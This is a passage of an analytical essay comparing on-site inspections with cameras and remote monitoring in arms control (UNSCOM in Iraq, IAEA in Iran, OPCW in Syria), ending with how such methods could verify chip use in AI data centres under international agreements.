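After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and to make sure it did not rebuild them. By 1997, UNSCOM had cameras and air samplers at Iraqi sites, and teams of inspectors based in Baghdad visited those sites. On 29 October 1997, Iraq told the Security Council that Americans could no longer take part in UNSCOM's work in Iraq.

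UNSCOM refused to carry out inspections without its American inspectors. *Letter dated 4 November 1997 from the Executive Chairman*, by UNSCOM's head (Butler, 1997), describes three teams that left their Baghdad base at 8:30 that morning and reached their sites at about nine. Iraqi officials offered to admit everyone except the Americans, so the teams turned round and were back at base by 9:30.

The cameras were still running, and within a day they showed a change. On 5 November, Butler told the Security Council that Iraq had apparently moved "significant pieces" of monitored equipment out of view and might be tampering with the cameras, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Official Suspects Iraq of Using Halt in Inspections to Hide Equipment*. The equipment had both civilian and military uses. Teams went out to look for it on 6 and 7 November, but Iraq stopped them too.

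Butler and his deputy, Charles Duelfer, gave reporters more details on 7 November, according to the United Nations' *Press Briefing by Special Commission on Iraqi Disarmament* (1997). Some screens had gone dark, and cameras that had shown what Butler called "relevant weapons" one day showed sandbags the next. Iraq was now turning the lights back on at the darkened sites, but Duelfer said "there was nothing there" when it did.

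*Letter dated 6 November 1997 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (Hasan, 1997) conveys a reply from the Iraqi foreign minister, who denied that anyone had tampered with a camera. He said that Iraq had moved the equipment to distant sites because it expected an American attack, as it had done in 1993, when American missiles hit one of its plants. He also said that Iraq would bring the equipment back, let inspectors examine it, and not use it for banned work in the meantime. He acknowledged that one UN camera had been damaged, at a site where a rocket engine exploded on its test stand during a permitted test.

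Although inspections had stopped a few days earlier, the cameras established that something had changed and roughly when. They could not show where the equipment had gone or why. Butler didn't know whether it was still behind the sandbags, or how many sites were affected. An inspector could have quickly looked behind the sandbags and examined the test stand for signs of an explosion, but Iraq would not admit the teams on terms that UNSCOM accepted.

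The air samplers could reveal chemical weapons work even when a camera showed only a wall. But someone had to change each sampler's cassette regularly and take it to a laboratory in Baghdad, and Iraq prevented a team from doing this at one of the sites. So the samplers, which were meant to cover the time between visits, stopped being useful soon after the visits stopped. Butler said that some of the sites could switch to chemical weapons work within days, because the same equipment could make aspirin or mustard gas.

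The inspectors returned on 21 November, a little over three weeks after Iraq's announcement. The Commission's members held an emergency session the same day. Their report, which Butler (1997) forwarded to the Security Council in *Letter dated 22 November 1997 from the Executive Chairman*, notes the return but does not mention the missing equipment. The members asked Butler to assess how far the interruption had set back the Commission's work, so UNSCOM did not yet know how much it had lost when the inspectors came back.

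Inspectors who found the equipment back in its place could check serial numbers and take samples, which might reveal traces of a banned chemical in a reactor vessel. But they couldn't establish by looking at a clean vessel in late November that nobody had used it earlier in the month. Butler had warned that if the crisis went on, the Commission would soon have to rebuild its baseline, the record of what Iraq had, from the beginning.

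### Iran: cameras that nobody could watch

In Iran, the verifier first lost access to the camera footage. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran limited its uranium enrichment in return for relief from economic sanctions, and accepted more monitoring than its ordinary safeguards agreement required. The deal stalled in 2018, and from May 2019 Iran gradually reduced its compliance. On 23 February 2021 it stopped applying the deal's additional monitoring measures altogether.

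According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (9 June 2022), Iran and the agency agreed that the cameras would keep running and that Iran would hold the recordings under seal. Inspectors could service the cameras every three months but could not view the recordings. The agency hoped to recover its continuity of knowledge if Iran returned to the nuclear deal.

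At the storeroom, this would be like locking the recorder in the manager's safe and putting the inspector's seal on the door. The manager can't alter the footage without breaking the seal, and the inspector can't watch it without the manager's consent. A violation in March 2021 could therefore have gone unnoticed for years, even if a camera recorded it.

Since February 2021, inspectors have also been unable to visit places Iran had not declared, because Iran ended the wider rights of access that had allowed this. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) describes one place they had visited earlier, a site at Varamin that no camera had ever covered. The agency believes it was a secret pilot plant for processing uranium between 1999 and 2003. Most of its buildings were torn down in 2004, but samples that inspectors took in August 2020 still contained man-made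 uranium particles.

### The gap at Karaj

In June 2021 an incident at a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj damaged some of the IAEA's equipment and destroyed data. The IAEA did not state the cause in its report. The agency did not install new cameras until December, and it could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime.

The delay in replacing the cameras at Karaj mattered more than the damage to them. It left a gap of about six months at a workshop whose products are small enough to store almost anywhere. If inspectors had replaced the cameras within a week, they would have had only one short gap to explain. The Jerusalem Post quotes Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, as complaining in November 2021 that lack of access to Karaj was seriously affecting the agency's ability to restore continuity of knowledge. Grossi also told the agency's Board of Governors,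 in remarks that the International Crisis Group reproduces, that the agency's confidence in the record had been "declining over time".

Inspectors had sealed a set of machines at Natanz, and the intact seals proved that nobody was using them. Iran asked for cameras instead, and the IAEA (2022) reports that inspectors installed them on 12 April 2022 and then removed the seals, which allowed Iran to run the machines. The agency had been able to check the seals on the spot, but it might never see the new footage if that went into storage like the footage from the other cameras under the deal.

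### What the agency lost in June 2022

On 8 June 2022, the IAEA's Board passed a resolution that called on Iran to explain the uranium particles at three undeclared sites, including Varamin. In a letter that day, Iran told the agency that equipment going beyond Iran's safeguards agreement would have to be removed. Between 9 and 11 June, inspectors removed 27 cameras, an online enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at a plant that makes heavy water, a material used in some reactors. They stored everything on site under the agency's seals.

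Iran removed some monitoring cameras, but about 40 that its safeguards agreement required were to stay, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The removed cameras had covered, among other things, the workshops that made rotor tubes, which are the spinning cylinders of centrifuges, and bellows, the flexible joints between sections of a rotor tube. A state would need a supply of both to equip a secret enrichment plant.

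The IAEA thought it could restore continuity of knowledge after a break in monitoring of up to three or four weeks. The break lasted longer, and by 28 February 2023, the date of its report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the agency had concluded that it could not restore continuity of knowledge over centrifuge production even if Iran fully returned to the deal. The table shows what the agency's reports of June 2022 and February 2023 imply for each period.

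| Period | Record of centrifuge production | What the IAEA could still establish |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Data that the agency could check | Verified at the time |
| February 2021 to June 2022, most workshops | Footage under seal in Iran | A satisfactory picture, if Iran releases the footage and its records and they agree |
| June to December 2021, Karaj | Some data lost, new cameras only in December | Whether Iran's figures fit the other evidence, but not a full record |
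| From June 2022 | None | A new count from scratch, with no way to exclude much higher earlier production |

Even for the second row, the agency would have needed more than stored footage. It would first have had to confirm that the recordings were genuine and complete, then compare them with Iran's declarations and production records. It would also have wanted the wider access rights that Iran had withdrawn.

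The loss in the last row is permanent because inspectors can't go back and observe what a workshop produced in 2022, although they can measure material again if they can find it. To set a new baseline, inspectors would count the centrifuges Iran shows them and start a new record. In a hypothetical case where Iran declared 10,000 centrifuges and inspectors counted 10,000, the figures would match even if another 2,000 were in a tunnel inspectors didn't know about.

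### Visits without the extra cameras

The agency kept much better track of uranium than of centrifuges. Inspectors still had regular access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, but could no longer get daily access on request. By June 2025, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, and it had verified 432.9 kg of that, or 98%. The roughly 40 remaining cameras may have contributed to this, along with the visits.

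Even with visits to Natanz, from February 2021 the agency could verify the main plant's output only after operators had removed the product from the machines, and it had to estimate what was still inside. At the heavy-water plant, which it could no longer monitor at all, it used commercial satellite images. These showed that the plant was running but not how much it produced.

### The surprise visit at Fordow

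A January 2023 visit to Fordow, an underground enrichment plant in Iran, is often cited as a success for unannounced inspection. The plant had two cascades, or groups of linked centrifuges, each with 166 advanced IR-6 machines. How the cascades are connected affects how far the plant can enrich uranium.

In November 2022, Iran declared that it would connect the two cascades and enrich uranium up to 60%. Another IAEA report titled *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) records that inspectors confirmed the arrangement on 22 November. The agency then told Iran that it would inspect Fordow more often and more thoroughly.

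The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (1 February 2023) describes two unannounced inspections of Fordow, on 16 and 21 January. On the second visit, inspectors found the cascades connected in a way that was "substantially different" from the declared one. According to the agency, Iran then explained that it had made the change on 16 January, after the inspectors had left.

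Whatever the reason for the timing, it fits the violator in the detection model who waits for the inspector to leave. It gained Iran five days at most. If inspectors came at random, once every five days on average, they would have a 63% chance of arriving within five days of a change and an 86% chance within ten. At 1.6 inspections a year, roughly the average across all IAEA-safeguarded facilities, the chance of arriving within five days would be about 2%. The high frequency of visits to Fordow therefore mattered at least as much as the lack of warning.

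Surprise probably helped too, because modified pipework on one cascade made it easier to change how the plant ran. The inspectors also took environmental samples on 22 January, according to Daily Sabah, and these contained particles of uranium enriched to as much as 83.7%, well above the declared 60%. Iran said "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred during enrichment. The particles show that some of the gas reached that level, but not how much.

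The report of 1 February attributes the discovery at Fordow to the inspection and does not mention any camera at the plant, so the case does not show that a surprise visit can succeed where a camera has failed. The online enrichment monitor that the agency lost in 2022 had been at Natanz. Some of the 40 or so remaining cameras may have been at Fordow, but the agency's account does not identify any that covered these pipes. A camera aimed at a doorway would have missed the change. A monitor on the right pipe might have detected it within hours, but only if the new connections altered the enrichment of the gas flowing through that pipe.

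Iran rejected the finding and blamed an inspector's misunderstanding in a note to the agency, which the IAEA circulated to member states as *Communication datée du 6 février 2023 reçue de la mission permanente* (2023). According to Iran, the design document for Fordow had described this way of operating for months and stated that the cascades could run separately or together. Iran also said that the inspectors phoned Vienna, checked the process again on 25 January and accepted orally that there was no problem. An Iranian spokesman quoted by L'Orient Today said that the inspector "realized his mistake".

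The IAEA reports that Iran handed over an updated design document on 25 January that reflected the new arrangement, but Iran maintains in its note that the document had not changed. If Iran did supply an update, it is hard to see why it would have done so for something it had already declared. Grossi repeated the finding to the Board in March and added that Iran had agreed to more frequent and more intensive checks at Fordow (IAEA, 2023). The agency's account seems stronger, but outsiders can't settle the dispute because the design document is confidential.

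Camera footage of the same pipes would not have settled the dispute either. Both sides agree on what the inspectors looked at, but they disagree over what Iran had declared.

### After the strikes of 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. In July, Iran's president signed a law that suspended cooperation with the agency.

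Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran declared that agreement over on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency again stopped its work.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, reports that of Iran's 22 declared facilities, inspectors had recently visited only the three units of the Bushehr nuclear power plant, on 1–3 June. The agency could no longer give the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stock, and it called its loss of continuity of knowledge at the damaged sites a matter of the utmost urgency. The figure of 440.9 kg is for the stock just before the first attack. The report mentions no camera footage from Iran since then, so any safeguards cameras that still worked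 had not made up for the missing inspectors.

Satellites were the main substitute, and they had the same weakness as UNSCOM's cameras. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. When the agency asked to go in and check, Iran replied that the site had suffered illegal military attacks.

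The agency also does not know exactly where Iran's new enrichment facility at Isfahan is. Iran informed it of the plant shortly before the first attack, which forced inspectors to cancel their first visit. The agency has offered to start with the design papers at an office in Tehran, which would at least give it a declaration to check the plant against.

Little had changed by late 2026. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors returned to Bushehr in September and that the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council the same month. At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi asked for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In its next report, dated 13 November, the agency proposed "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return. According to JNS's *IAEA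 chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), the report gave Iran's position that inspections could not resume until the American military threat was over.

### Is the loss of access itself a warning?

Shutting out inspectors or cameras is stronger evidence of a violation when honest governments rarely do it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a serious violation before a crisis is 10%, and that a violator would withdraw access 60% of the time. If honest governments would do so 3% of the time, a withdrawal raises the chance of a violation to 69%. If honest governments in a bitter dispute would do so 40% of the time, a withdrawal raises the chance only to 14%. This is why a withdrawal in calm times is much stronger evidence of a violation than one during a dispute.

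The removal of cameras in June 2022 appears to have been a political move by Iran. It coincided with the Board's resolution, and the Arms Control Association describes it as retaliation. Iran called the resolution "hasty and unbalanced" and said it was ending voluntary measures taken as a sign of goodwill, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The head of its nuclear organisation said in July that the 27 cameras would stay off until the parties restored the 2015 deal, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Seals Cameras Installed At Nuclear Facilities By UN Watchdog* (2022). Iran ended only measures that it was not legally obliged to keep, as one would expect if it was using the cameras as a bargaining chip.

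The gap could still do harm, even if the motive was political. The same legal line happened to remove the agency's view of centrifuge production, and Iran could take advantage of that in its workshops whether or not anyone had planned it. The resolution was a hard choice because pressing Iran about old traces of uranium put current monitoring at risk. In a separate analysis, the Arms Control Association argued that the resolution was still necessary because Iran had not credibly explained the particles. Had the Board kept quiet to save the cameras, any government with voluntary monitoring would have learned that it could avoid questions by threatening to end that monitoring.

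Iraq's case is more suspicious. After the 1993 attack, it had reason to fear an air strike, and moving valuable equipment was a sensible precaution. But that fear explains less well why Iraq refused to let a full team see where the equipment had gone. Iraq might have answered that Americans on the team would pass the new location to their air force, since it was already accusing UNSCOM's surveillance flights of spying for the United States. It could still have proposed another way to verify the equipment immediately, but in his letter the foreign minister offered an inspection only after the equipment was returned.

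The first break in inspections in Iran after June 2025 doesn't suggest a hidden motive, because the agency itself withdrew its inspectors while the country was under attack. The later refusals are harder to assess. Mohammed reports in *Grossi* that, according to Iranian officials, the bombing has blocked every route to the underground sites. That could well be true at Fordow or in the tunnels at Isfahan, but it would not explain why the agency's June 2026 report records no recent access to ten other facilities the 2025 strikes left undamaged, including a research reactor in Tehran.

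The danger of further attacks would explain more. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, reports that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, argued in November 2026 that holding Iran responsible for the disruption reversed cause and effect. Yet Iran admitted inspectors to Bushehr in June, little more than a month after it had last reported an attack there. Bushehr runs on low-enriched Russian fuel and is among the least sensitive sites in the programme. Iran's choice of sites therefore fits a wish to protect secrets better than a general concern for safety, although the secrets could be military, such as which tunnels survived the bombing.

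In its November 2026 report, the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material. This means it lacked the evidence to rule out a diversion, which is a weaker claim than finding that one took place.

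## What moves the balance between visits and cameras?

In Iraq and Iran, political crises determined which checks continued. In calmer times the inspectorate has more choice, and its first constraint is usually money.

### Do cameras save inspectors' time?

The IAEA began sending data from some of its unattended equipment straight to headquarters in 1998, partly so that inspectors could visit less often. It estimated that this saved about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010. At the agency's rate of 300 person-days to a person-year, that is less than one inspector's work for a year.

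A regression study from 2024 did not find even this saving. It used the IAEA's annual figures from 1980 to 2022 to estimate how total person-days varied with eight factors, including the number of facilities, the amount of nuclear material and the number of remote data streams. Each additional data stream was associated with about 2.5 more person-days a year, while each additional state under Integrated Safeguards was associated with about 176 fewer. Integrated Safeguards is a lighter set of checks for states where the agency has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. At power reactors, for example, it lets the agency verify spent fuel once a year instead of every three months.

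Neither estimate is reliable. The study had at most 43 yearly observations for eight factors, and several of these factors rose together from the late 1990s. When two factors rise together, a regression can give one a large positive effect and the other a large negative one while fitting the data almost equally well. The results seem to fit this pattern, since each additional state with an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, was associated with an increase about as large as the decrease associated with Integrated Safeguards. A state needs an Additional Protocol before it can have Integrated Safeguards, so the two effects nearly cancel for a state with both.

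The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The agency applied Integrated Safeguards in 69 states in 2022, so a saving of 176 person-days per state would total about 12,100 person-days. Inspectors spent just over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Taken literally, these figures imply that the scheme had almost halved the agency's fieldwork. In 2004, when the scheme was three years old, Xerri and Nackaerts put the saving at about 5% of all person-days.

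The result for remote data is weaker still. Remote data dropped out of the simplest version of the model, which kept only the clearly significant factors. When the analysis used the number of inspections instead of person-days, neither remote data nor Integrated Safeguards had a significant effect. Both effects returned when the model left out the factors that add to the agency's workload, but that version explained little of the variation between years. The data were also inconsistent, because the IAEA reported remote monitoring sometimes by facility, sometimes by state and sometimes by individual system.

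The agency's 277 person-days and the study's increase could both be right, because the agency compared its work with what the same facilities would have needed without the equipment, while the study compared one year with another. If the agency puts most of its remote equipment at the plants that need the most inspection, data streams and person-days will rise together even though each stream saves some work. Inspectors may also have used the saved time for other checks, as the study suggests. Neither figure includes the hours headquarters staff spend on the data.

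Cameras therefore cost much less than keeping a person at the door day and night. There is little evidence that they reduce the total work compared with a visit every few months, although they do cover the time between visits. At the JNC-1 site in Japan, national inspectors spent about 30% fewer person-days after boundary instruments and random visits replaced a much heavier routine.

### Who pays for what

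The balance can depend as much on the source of the money as on the amount. In 1985 a group of the largest contributors to the United Nations recommended that the IAEA's regular budget grow only with inflation, and the budget has stayed close to that since. Member states can give more voluntarily, and the agency can spend these contributions on equipment, software and training, but not directly on inspections. A government that wants to strengthen safeguards will therefore find it easier to pay for a camera than for a visit, even if the agency needs the visit more.

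Facilities may prefer cameras because an inspector needs an escort and may interrupt work, while a camera needs little attention once installed. But someone has to pay for the installation. In Canada, the IAEA had finished installing cameras at one reactor site by mid-2025 and was still discussing costs and funding for equipment at others.

### Legal access and earned trust

Cameras need legal permission just as visits do. In June 2025, 13 states with little or no declared nuclear material still had an old form of agreement that suspends the IAEA's right to carry out verification there. The IAEA says it can no longer draw a conclusion about these states, a gap that more cameras in other states would not fill.

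Where the agency has access, it sets the number of checks partly by how a state could obtain material for a weapon. It estimates how long each possible route would take, counting two years or less as near-term and five years or more as long-term. Short routes and those that involve sensitive material, such as separated plutonium, get more frequent and more thorough checks. A well-trusted state with a reprocessing plant can therefore expect more inspectors than an equally trusted one with a single research reactor.

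By mid-2025 the agency had applied its latest version of this method to 45 states. It had already concluded that none of them had undeclared material or activities. The expected number of field activities a year stayed the same or fell for almost all of these states and rose slightly for a few.

Trust leads to fewer routine visits, but cameras do not simply replace them. States earn that trust by granting wide access, usually through several years of heavier scrutiny, and the agency keeps the wider access afterwards. The agency also wants to randomise its checks better and use more advanced technology. Better randomisation is sensible because a state planning a violation could behave well for years to earn a lighter regime, and random visits limit how much it could exploit that regime.

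### When travel became difficult

The COVID-19 pandemic made visits take much more staff time but did not affect cameras in the same way. In 2021, quarantine added 2,136 calendar days to IAEA staff's time in the field, over 14% of the total and about seven person-years, during which they could not inspect anything. Data from remote equipment kept arriving and helped the agency maintain continuity of knowledge. By 2022 the agency had more than 1,790 data streams, but they came from only 32 states.

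The agency made unusual efforts to keep visiting. Some inspectors drove across Europe. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* reports that the agency chartered aircraft for inspections for the first time and flew 78 inspectors and technical staff to four countries between March and May 2020. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States paid for the flights. The three European governments also gave €750,000 towards the extra cost of visits to Iran. Evidently neither the agency nor these governments thought remote data could replace inspectors, even for a few months.

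Distance also mattered. The agency's regional offices in Canada and Japan carried out 71 inspections in the same three months, with fewer difficulties than teams travelling from Vienna. An inspectorate that expects borders to close can therefore base staff near the facilities to keep visits going, as well as install cameras.

### Syria: filming a site that inspectors could not reach

In 2013, Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons in the middle of a civil war. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the international ban on these weapons, could not send inspectors to two of Syria's 23 declared sites because of the fighting. According to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Mission Update* (2013), Syrian personnel filmed one of these sites, near Aleppo, with sealed cameras, following guidance from the inspection team. The pictures showed a dismantled and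 long-abandoned building with extensive battle damage, which matched Syria's declaration.

Footage shot by the inspected party would normally be poor evidence, but the seal made this recording hard to alter, and the mission authenticated the time and place. Millennium Post's *Inspectors verify all but one of Syria’s chemical facilities* reports that inspectors had fitted the camera with GPS, so the crew could not easily have filmed a different building. The inspectors' guidance also limited the crew's choice of what to show.

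The question also suited a camera, since anyone can see from a picture whether a building is in ruins. But the footage showed only the building's state on the day of filming. It was unclear when the damage had occurred, and a camera could not establish what had been inside before or where it had gone.

In *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*, Trapp (2015) calls the method acceptable for places that inspectors could not reach, and notes that the OPCW had never used it before. The OPCW also relied on remote monitoring and recorded data during some destruction work, where inspectors would normally have stayed on site throughout. Trapp is confident that the destruction was done properly and that nobody diverted any material. His verdict is not independent, because he wrote the review for the OPCW, which commented on his conclusions before publication.

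His confidence rests on more than cameras. The OPCW could compare records of its first inspections with records of the chemicals' movement, loading at the port of Latakia, unloading abroad and destruction. Staff screened a random selection with a portable spectrometer before loading, and took samples for analysis once the chemicals had left Syria. A drum of water substituted for a chemical agent would have looked the same on film, but would probably have failed one of these tests.

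Remote equipment was also used for a simpler task, showing that tunnels once used for chemical weapons production stayed closed. Nothing should happen at a closed tunnel, so any movement warrants a question. But the OPCW then had to settle the legal status of equipment that remained in Syria after the destruction work ended. Visits also faced a legal problem, because only some staff received the multiple-entry visas that the chemical weapons treaty requires, and these lasted just six months. Inspectors who must apply for a visa before each trip cannot arrive unannounced.

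In Syria, the greatest weakness was the list of sites. Al-Bab's *Outstanding issues fuel suspicion Syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020) reports that all the banned chemicals Syria had declared were gone from the country by 2014, and that the OPCW later verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. Yet according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026), a new government has begun to destroy further materials that the OPCW identified. The old government's declaration was evidently incomplete, and better footage of the declared sites would not have revealed this.

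When visits are dangerous, a verifier therefore relies more on cameras, but mainly to confirm the state of places it already knows about. This was also true in Ukraine, where the IAEA credits remote data and unattended equipment with maintaining continuity of knowledge at facilities its inspectors had trouble reaching.

A state can also cite danger to argue against inspections. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made the normal implementation of safeguards "legally untenable" (IAEA, 2026). The threat was real, as the attacks later that month showed. But if a verifier accepts cameras in place of visits whenever a state cites danger, violators have a reason to cite it. The OPCW's example suggests a stricter rule, under which footage replaces a visit to a particular place and inspectors follow up when they can.

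### Secrets and privacy

Secrecy can favour either method, depending on whether the secret is visible from the spot the verifier needs to watch. At centrifuge plants, it favours rare visits over a camera in the hall. At a storeroom, it may favour a camera, which can face the door without showing the research next door, whereas an inspector walking through the building might see that research.

Someone can also copy or steal a recording years later, a risk that a visit doesn't create. Encryption reduces this risk, and Trapp cites the OPCW's encrypted link between Syria and headquarters as an improvement made during the mission. But he warns that strict secrecy can keep information from staff who need it. An analyst who isn't allowed to see the movement records, for example, can't tell whether a lorry on film had permission to be there.

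Workers' privacy is a separate matter from the facility's secrets. Some Dutch poultry farmers refused to take part in research because of the cameras. Sensors that record less may meet less resistance, since a chip that registers only a change of boots reveals less about someone than a film of the room. In the Québec trials that put chips in people's shoes, Racicot and colleagues asked five participants whether they found the chips intrusive, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the median answer was 1. All five had volunteered, so this is weak evidence of how people who would have refused feel about the chips.

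### What can software find in the footage?

The IAEA had more than 1,300 cameras in 2021, according to Wagman and Nicula-Golovei's *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*. If each took only one picture every ten minutes, they would produce about 68 million pictures a year. A reviewer looking at one picture a second would need about 19,000 hours to see them all, or roughly 2,400 eight-hour days.

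Simple software flags any picture in which something has changed. The deep-learning software that the agency now uses at some facilities can also detect particular kinds of object, so in principle it could flag a fuel container and ignore a worker sweeping the floor. If it flagged 1% of the 68 million pictures and a person spent ten seconds on each, the review would take about 1,900 hours instead of 19,000.

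A false alarm takes ten seconds to dismiss if a reviewer can do so by looking at the picture, but it may take several days if she has to send an inspector. A missed event creates no work at first, so it is easy to overlook, but it could be the theft that the camera was there to catch. The software should therefore flag more pictures wherever a person can check them quickly. For one camera that takes a picture every ten minutes, raising the share of flagged pictures from 1% to 3% adds only about three hours of review a year. Across 1,300 cameras, it adds about 3,800 hours, so the agency might do this only for its most sensitive material.

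The IAEA plans to add a second detection algorithm to complement its own. As with combining visits and cameras, the second check adds little if the same problem, such as poor lighting, defeats both. The false alarms from both add up whether or not they share a weakness.

The IAEA's 2025 account of its software gives no rate for missed events or false alarms. The closest measurements come from the turkey farm in Québec, where the team compared automatic sensors with a camera. Those sensors did not analyse footage, so the figures show how automated monitoring can fail but cannot be used to estimate the agency's error rate.

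| One month at the barn entrance | Camera | Sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 105 | 81 |
| Exits | 104 | 163 |

The sensors missed nearly a quarter of the entries, overcounted exits by 57%, and reported many boot violations that the camera did not show. An earlier system of the same general type detected about 96% of the relevant events in a hospital and raised no false alarms. Differences between the two systems explain part of the gap, but much of the overcounting came from the shape of the barn's entrance. Software that works well in one storage hall may likewise do badly in another, so the IAEA has good reason to authorise its software facility by facility.

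Ordinary footage contains hardly any thefts, so an inspectorate cannot use it to measure how often the software misses one. It could stage thefts instead. If staff carried out 300 test removals and the software flagged every one, the inspectorate could be 95% confident that the software misses fewer than 1% of removals of that kind. A canister disguised as a toolbox might still get past the software, so the tests should include disguises. Reviewers should also look at a random sample of the pictures that the software did not flag.

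### Does better review replace visits?

Better review of recordings can replace trips made only to collect or watch them. Some of the OPCW's remote monitoring in Syria also replaced inspectors who would otherwise have stayed to watch. But inspectors still have to travel to measure material and take samples.

Carrie Mathews, the IAEA's outreach coordinator for safeguards, described the benefit similarly, telling Wagman and Nicula-Golovei that technology lets inspectors concentrate on inspections instead of reports and repetitive tasks. The regression study did not find fewer person-days, which is consistent with her account, though that evidence is weak.

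Faster review can also make visits more useful. If a reviewer finds an unexplained movement within a day, an inspector can reach the storeroom while the workers still remember the movement and before anyone has had months to replace the canister. Some visits should still be random, because inspectors who went only where the software flagged a problem would never learn what it had missed.

### How the inspected adapt

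People on the Québec farms gradually went back to their old habits in front of the cameras. Deliberate violators instead look for whatever stays the same in the monitoring. An inspectorate can freely change the date of a visit, but moving a camera takes a technician and often the facility's consent. As violators adapt, the balance therefore shifts towards visits, provided that the visits are randomly timed.

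Seals have a similar weakness when nobody comes to check them. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) describes cylinders that the OPCW wanted to remove from Syria as evidence in an investigation of a suspected chemical attack. Syria refused, so the cylinders went into sealed containers that it was not to open or move without written consent. Syria later claimed that an air strike had destroyed the cylinders at a site 60 km from where they were supposed to be. An inspector could have used the seals to check whether anyone had opened the containers, but only if the containers were still available to examine.

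Review software creates a new risk, because a violator can learn what the software misses. This will happen gradually if inspectors ask about every movement the software flags and no others. The facility could test the software safely by carrying harmless objects past the camera in different ways and seeing which movements lead to questions. Inspectors can make this test much less informative by also asking about randomly chosen movements that the software did not flag.

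## What could visits and cameras verify in an AI data centre?

A camera in an AI data centre can show that nobody removed a chip or opened its server, but not what the chip computed. Racks of chips look the same on film whether they are used to answer customers' questions or to train a model that an agreement bans. A camera can record the theft of a canister because the thief has to move it, but a forbidden computation involves no visible movement.

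Surprise visits are also somewhat less useful in a data centre than in an enrichment plant, because an operator can stop a computation in seconds, save its progress and resume once the inspector has left. Reconnecting centrifuges takes longer, which gave the IAEA's inspectors at Fordow a chance to see the arrangement they reported.

Visits and cameras are well suited to checking physical facts that limit what the chips could have done. Evidence about the computation itself mostly has to come from records, sensors or the chips.

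The proposals concern possible future agreements between states. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use the example of a ban on very large training runs. Training creates a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, while inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars evading the ban, and that the ban would have strong worldwide political support, comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

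### Which facts leave a trace?

By counting chips, inspectors can discover that one is missing days after it was removed, as they can with canisters. They can also examine the cabling. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly, and the cables between them stay in place when the run stops. An operator could unplug the cables before an inspector reached the hall, but this would take much longer than stopping a program, and a camera could record the work.

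A hidden room is harder to remove than a cable, but inspectors can find it only if they are allowed to walk around the building, compare it with the plans, and trace the power and cooling lines.

Electricity meters keep a record of past use. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a site's consumption with what its declared chips should draw. By their figures, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type in AI data centres, need about 130 megawatts, so a thousand undeclared chips would add only 1.3 megawatts. A 5% error in the site's estimate would equal the consumption of 5,000 chips. The comparison is especially difficult where a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary ones.

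Meter readings also reveal little about what the computing is for. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study gives the rate of false alarms.

A computation leaves a lasting trace only if something records it. An operator can edit an ordinary log undetected, but a tamper-evident log exposes the edit. For example, the operator could send the verifier an hourly hash, a short code calculated from the log. If the operator later changed an old entry, the log would no longer match the hash already sent. The log could still have been false from the start, so someone has to check it against other evidence.

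| Fact | How long the evidence lasts | What a visit can check | What a camera can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are present | Until someone replaces the missing ones | Number and identity | Whether anyone carries chips in or out |
| Chips are unaltered | Until someone swaps the altered ones | Seals, housings and test results | Whether anyone opens a server |
| Cabling matches the declaration | Until someone rewires the racks | Cables and switches | Whether anyone rewires them |
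| There is no hidden room | Usually for years | The building, with free access | Only what is in the frame |
| Power use is as expected | As long as the meter records survive | The meter and its seals | Whether anyone tampers with the meter |
| The workload is permitted | Seconds, without a log | Logs and code, with access | Almost nothing |

### What do the proposals assign to each method?

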